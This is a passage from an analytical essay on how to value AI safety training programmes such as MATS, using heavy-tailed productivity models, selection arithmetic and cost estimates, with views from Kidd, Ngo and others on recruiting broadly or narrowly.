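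Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants from three camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp and not before. Excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents (17 per cent) called the camp pivotal, which is 1.6 per cent of all 249 participants if nobody else felt the same. Holton and Yagudin estimated that the camps turned 5 to 10 per cent of participants into new researchers. With 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher cost between $6,000 and $60,000, and most likely $12,000 to $30,000.

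In the discussion, Holton converted the result into QARYs. At $30,000 per recruit and ten years of research each, the camp would yield 333 per million dollars. Another commenter replied that at a 20 per cent annual discount rate even an endless career is worth only five years, and that the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton lowered the figure to about 75 and said that a three-year delay before recruits start work would halve it again.

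None of these corrections concerned how good the recruits were. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that assessing quality could change their conclusion, but thought quality too hard to measure. They named a typical recruit and the one who seemed to have had the most impact, but didn't estimate the difference between the two, which could be large. If eight people are drawn at random from a field in which the top tenth of researchers produce half of the output, the most productive of the eight typically produces a little under half of the group's total.

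Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work. In a 2026 post on Multiplier, one of its grant-makers described a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. The survey asked for the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the funder's team supported. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, and 2 per cent named MATS, which was then quite new.

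This is good evidence that programmes reach promising people, since the funder chose the respondents for their promise, but weaker evidence about what the programmes caused. The survey left out everyone who attended a university group and then did something else, and people can name an influence even if they would have ended up in the same job without it. The survey also gave all 329 respondents equal weight, whereas someone studying the tail would want to know what the ten most productive named.

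The same post gives the usual argument for recruiting, known as the multiplier argument. Someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field almost doubles their own lifetime effect. The skew matters because a recruit may not be equally talented. If a researcher in the top tenth, who produces five times the average, recruits someone who looks typical (0.81 of the average), the gain is 16 per cent of the researcher's own effect. That easily justifies spending an afternoon on recruiting, but spending a year of a ten-year career on it would use up most of the gain.

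### What selection adds

Programmes rarely take people at random, and the gain from choosing them follows from the log-normal arithmetic. Suppose a panel scores applicants, and the scores have a correlation r with the logarithm of applicants' later output, which has a spread of σ. The formula for top shares then applies with rσ in place of σ. If the panel accepts the top fraction p, and the cut-off is z standard deviations above the average score, the people it accepts account for Φ(rσ − z) of everything the pool would produce. Dividing by p gives their average:

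average output of those accepted ÷ average output of the pool = Φ(rσ − z) ÷ p

If σ is 1.28 and the panel can predict a quarter of the variance, r is 0.5 and rσ is 0.64. At an acceptance rate of 7 per cent, z is 1.48, so the accepted applicants account for Φ(0.64 − 1.48) = Φ(−0.84), or 20 per cent, of the pool's output. They therefore average 2.9 times the pool's mean. If the panel can predict only 8 per cent of the variance, they average 1.9 times the mean.

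The table gives the multiple for four MATS acceptance rates. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022 and 15 per cent in summer 2023. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent of those who started an application and about 7 per cent of those who finished one.

| Share of variance the panel can predict | 33% accepted | 15% accepted | 7% accepted | 4.3% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
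| 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Attracting more applicants helps less than judging them better. Doubling the number of applicants, which lowers the acceptance rate from 15 to about 7 per cent, raises the average fellow's output by 14 to 25 per cent. Increasing the predictable share from 0.08 to 0.25 at a 7 per cent acceptance rate raises the average fellow's output by about 50 per cent.

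The formula also shows how selective a funder would have to be to find scientists like the Center for AI Safety's exceptional one. A funder who can predict half of the variance, which takes about a decade of results, would have to choose the top 0.5 per cent to get people who average nearly ten times the field's mean.

A multiple of 2.9 means that fellows are 2.9 times as productive as the average applicant, not the average safety researcher. Many applicants are beginners, and some would never become good researchers. For fellows to match the average researcher, the average applicant would have to be 35 per cent as productive as that researcher, or 53 per cent if the multiple is 1.9. The multiple can also rise when the fellows are no better. If a programme advertises more widely and attracts mostly weak candidates, its acceptance rate falls and the multiple rises, but it may admit the same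 people.

### The evidence from MATS

The most detailed evidence on selection is MATS (2026), a website with 31 analyses of the fellowship's applications and outcomes. It has no named author, so its figures are less trustworthy than those in MATS's own reports. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round. A language model scored the applications, mentors ranked the roughly 600 applicants who got through, and MATS made offers to about 120, or 5.5 per cent of those who applied.

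MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares information from fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. This information includes education, a programming test and, in later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence and publication record. In three successive main cohorts, with 57, 67 and 55 fellows, it explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variance in ratings. (The accompanying text gives less than 25 per cent for every cohort, which doesn't match the second and third figures.) The analysis concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking candidates within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

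These figures are the closest available estimates of r² for a safety programme, but they have three problems. The first is that a regression on so few people partly fits noise. The regression for the last cohort used at least seven features, and seven columns of random numbers would explain about 13 per cent of the variance among 55 people.

The second problem works in the opposite direction. The regressions include only people whom MATS had already admitted. If all of them program well, programming skill will explain little of the difference in their ratings, even if it separated them from the people MATS turned away. This may partly explain why the site also found that scores on the programming test predicted admission in three cohorts but did not correlate with mentors' ratings. MATS recommends dropping or de-emphasising the test, but these data cannot show how the people who failed it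 would have done.

Lastly, a rating after a few months is an imperfect measure of career output. If ratings correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of later output, and the application predicts output only through the ratings, r falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and the multiple at a 7 per cent acceptance rate falls from 2.9 to 2.2. A multiple of two to three seems a reasonable guess for MATS.

Publications are a later outcome, but cohorts have had different amounts of time to produce them. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 31 of the 33 fellows in one 2024 cohort had published, compared with 12 of 87 in a cohort that had finished about six months before the count. The older cohorts averaged 33 to 46 citations per fellow, and the median fellow in most of them had one paper. The mean is for citations and the median is for papers, so comparing them doesn't show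 how skewed either distribution is.

MATS's totals give a rough idea of the skew. MATS reports over 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations, an average of about 49 per paper, and a programme-wide h-index of 37. No more than 37 papers can therefore have over 37 citations, so at least three-quarters are below the average. If citations per paper follow a log-normal distribution, σ is at least 1.35. This σ describes variation among papers rather than researchers, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

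### What alumni surveys add

In a 2024 MATS survey, 78 per cent of responding alumni were working on AI alignment and 1.4 per cent on making AI more capable. Only 46 per cent of alumni replied. The share among all alumni working on alignment would be 36 per cent if none of the others were, and 90 per cent if all of them were.

A later survey, in 2025, asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Among those whose answers MATS could link to a cohort, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three could help fellows get jobs without making them better researchers. If the number of jobs is fixed, some of the fellows' gains come at the expense of people who would otherwise have got those jobs. But employers can also use references to identify good researchers, and in a field where productivity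 is very unequal, that information may be worth as much as the training.

### Why ratings out of ten hide the tail

Mentors' ratings have hardly changed between cohorts. MATS reports averages of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 for four main cohorts, with 25 to 35 per cent of fellows counting as high quality. We can learn almost nothing about exceptional people from this stability, because the scale stops at 10. With an average of 7.3, nobody can score more than 1.4 times the average. If a tenth of fellows scored 10, they would receive 14 per cent of the points, even if they went on to produce half of the output.

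If one fellow in a cohort of 60 turns out to be 30 times as productive as the average researcher and the others are average, that fellow raises the cohort's mean output by nearly half but its mean rating by less than 0.05.

Mentors also differ in how they use the top of the scale. In summer 2023 they gave 18 per cent of projects a 10 for how strongly they wanted the work to continue, so the ratings could not distinguish the best project from the tenth best. One mentor said they gave 7s and 8s to people who excited them and hesitated to go higher.

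Mentors may think in ratios, so that each extra point means roughly twice the output and a 10 produces about as much as eight 7s. Averaging the ratings would then average the logarithms of output, which, converted back to output, gives the median of a log-normal distribution instead of its mean. Two cohorts could have the same average rating and very different total output.

### Broad intake or a narrow search

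People who agree that output is heavy-tailed still disagree about whom to recruit. Coefficient Giving's grant-maker argues for more programmes and events because they reliably change what people work on. In her experience, events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. She would also like many people who would only just get hired at safety organisations to run such programmes instead.

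Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, takes a similar view in Cognitive Revolution's January 2026 podcast *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He compares MATS to an index fund because it supports many approaches to safety instead of betting on one. He accepts that growth might lower the average quality of researchers but expects the field to achieve more in total. He argues that introductory courses can admit many people as long as later programmes and grant-makers keep their standards high.

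Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the original curriculum for BlueDot's course, has moved the other way. He used to suspect that the people who took AI risk seriously early on were mostly lucky. He now thinks they were good, that the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately those early arrivals, and that outreach should aim precisely at the very best people. He says people who need a softened message before they get involved seldom think clearly about the problem.

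Several people disagreed with Ngo. One replied that filtering is expensive and error-prone, so even very good people may never hear the ideas unless they circulate widely. Another had been at a college from which about a dozen people now work full time on AI safety, many more than from other colleges at the same university, and thought this looked more like friends influencing one another than independent insight. Ngo said that he had needed a lot of social proof before he joined the field.

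A heavy tail alone doesn't justify a narrow search. Suppose 1,430 people apply, σ is 1.28 and the panel can predict a quarter of the variance. The average productivity of those admitted would be 2.9 times the pool's mean if a programme took 100 people, and 4.3 times if it took only the 20 it rated highest. But the 80 people rejected by the smaller programme would still average 2.5 times the pool's mean, so turning them away makes sense only if they cost a great deal to train or make the others less productive.

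The narrow programme is also more likely to miss the best person in the pool. The 100 would include that person about 60 per cent of the time, and the 20 about 27 per cent. If the panel could predict half of the variance, those chances would rise to about 90 and 60 per cent. A funder who cares only about exceptional people therefore still has a reason to admit many, especially when the panel judges badly. Ngo's position makes more sense if he can recognise exceptional people much more reliably than an admissions panel.

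It also makes sense if ordinary recruits harm the field. A critic who recruits for Lightcone, another non-profit in the field, said in late 2025 that the quality of the median MATS participant had fallen over several cohorts. He claimed that half of participants could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disagreed, citing mentors' ratings and programming scores that had risen consistently. The website's ratings are flat, which supports neither of them. Kidd and the critic are probably measuring different things, since Kidd acknowledged that mentors increasingly look for people who can run experiments well, and the critic wants people who understand strategy.

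In 2023 MATS addressed similar worries about growing too fast, including that programmes might train people who end up advancing AI instead of making it safer. This does happen. Someone who helped run recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the workshops' clearest effect on any participant was leading one to take a job at OpenAI developing more capable AI. Kidd estimates that about 2 per cent of MATS alumni do such work at leading companies. If 80 in every 100 alumni work on safety, the two advancing AI would cancel the benefit if each did 40 times as much harm as the average safety worker does good. That much harm would be extreme for an ordinary employee but conceivable for someone who makes an important breakthrough.

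### Founders and mentors

Kidd thinks the field undervalues founders. He reports that mentor applications grow 2.2-fold a year, faster than fellow applications, while safety research jobs grow much more slowly. When jobs are scarce, a new researcher mostly displaces someone else, but a founder whose organisation has 20 posts makes room for 20 people, provided the money would not otherwise have funded safety posts. About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for founders and people who want to run programmes.

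Founders probably vary in impact at least as much as researchers do, because a successful organisation can grow and a failed one closes. A programme that produces many founders is therefore even harder to judge by its typical graduate.

Mentors' time limits how many people a programme can train. In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Kidd said that training and mentorship, rather than money, are generally the tightest constraint on producing safety researchers. In particular, the field needs people who can choose and lead projects. Many people apply to mentor, but MATS accepted only 27 per cent of them for its winter 2026 programme, so time with mentors it considers good is scarce. These mentors are also likely to be among the most productive researchers, and mentoring takes time from their own work.

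This is partly why MATS chooses fellows so carefully. In summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody. MATS said that year that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and that most of its expected impact came from its most promising scholars.

### One programme of 100 fellows

The invented field of 1,000 researchers shows how much these questions matter. Suppose a programme trains 100 fellows and adds 100 researcher-years to the field. It could do so by bringing in ten people who would otherwise have stayed out and who each work for ten years, or by getting all 100 fellows into research a year earlier. Kidd considers speeding up entry the more important effect of MATS.

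Suppose also that each fellow takes 40 hours of a mentor's time, including the time spent reading applications. That is 4,000 hours in total, or two researcher-years. If the mentors belong to the top tenth of the field, their years are worth five times the average. When contributions add up, the mentors' time is therefore worth 10 in a million.

When only the best result counts, a random member of the top tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of being the field's best researcher, whose year is worth 230 in a million, so the loss from two mentor-years is about 5 in a million. The table gives the value of the added years under both rules for four kinds of recruit, assuming a panel that can predict a quarter of the variance.

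| Recruits | Contributions add up | After mentor time | Only the best result counts | After mentor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the predicted top tenth of the field | 260 | 250 | 270 | 260 |
| Random draws from the field | 100 | 90 | 37 | 32 |
| People who look typical | 81 | 71 | 5 | 1 |
| People certain to be at the median | 44 | 34 | 0 | −5 |

(All values are in millionths of the probability of catastrophe.)

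If contributions add up, a programme of people who look typical is worth about 80 per cent of the value given by the usual head count, and mentor time reduces its value only modestly. If only the best result counts, the same programme is worth barely more than the mentor time it uses. Mentors would lose less time if fellows save them work, as MATS says they do by acting as research assistants. A fellow who saves a mentor 40 hours would offset all the mentor time they use.

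A programme can be worth the average even if most of the people it adds look typical. If 90 of the added years come from people who look typical and ten from the predicted top tenth, the total before mentor time is 99 in a million under the first rule and 31 under the second, about the same as for random draws. The head count is therefore a fair estimate for a programme that attracts its share of promising people, but too high for one that loses them to other routes into the field.

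The difference also changes the cost per average researcher-year. MATS offers fellows in its winter 2027 programme $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing, so a technical fellow could cost over $60,000 for 12 weeks before housing, meals and staff. At an assumed $80,000 each, 100 fellows cost $8 million. If contributions add up, and after subtracting mentor time, that is $89,000 per average researcher-year if the fellows are random draws, $113,000 if they look typical and $235,000 if they are certain to be at the median. These figures exclude the recruits' later salaries.

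### What a programme should record

In 2023 a reader suggested to MATS that one to five scholars in each cohort might account for most of its impact. A team member found this plausible and said MATS wanted to investigate it. The log-normal field with a σ of 1.28 gives a similar result. In a cohort of 60, the top five scholars would produce a little under half of the output, and the top scholar about a fifth.

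To find out, a programme would have to publish the whole distribution of outcomes, including the people who produced nothing. The mean, the median and the top tenth's share of the same measure would be enough to estimate σ. The programme should measure every cohort after the same amount of time, perhaps two and five years after they finish. Papers and citations would be a start, but it could also ask senior researchers how many average colleagues they would give up to keep each person. The answer can be negative, and it has no upper limit, so it can reveal a tail that a rating out of ten hides.

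The programme should also record the panel's score for each applicant before the fellows arrive. It can then estimate r² directly by comparing the scores with what the applicants produced five years later. The comparison should include rejected applicants, since looking at fellows alone understates how well the panel can judge the whole pool.

Applicants who nearly got in are especially useful for measuring what the training adds. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in 2026. If it compared the later output of those who never got a place with that of the fellows it ranked just above them, most of the difference would come from the programme. One cohort would give too noisy an estimate, but with five cohorts, each with 60 people per group, and σ at 1.28, the standard error of the difference in average output falls to 17 per cent of the mean. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it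 could collect five in under two years, though it would then have to wait for the results.

A programme should record how many hours its mentors spend on each fellow and what those mentors would otherwise have done. Without this, a funder cannot tell whether a mentor's next hour should go to an additional fellow, the most promising fellow, or the mentor's own research.
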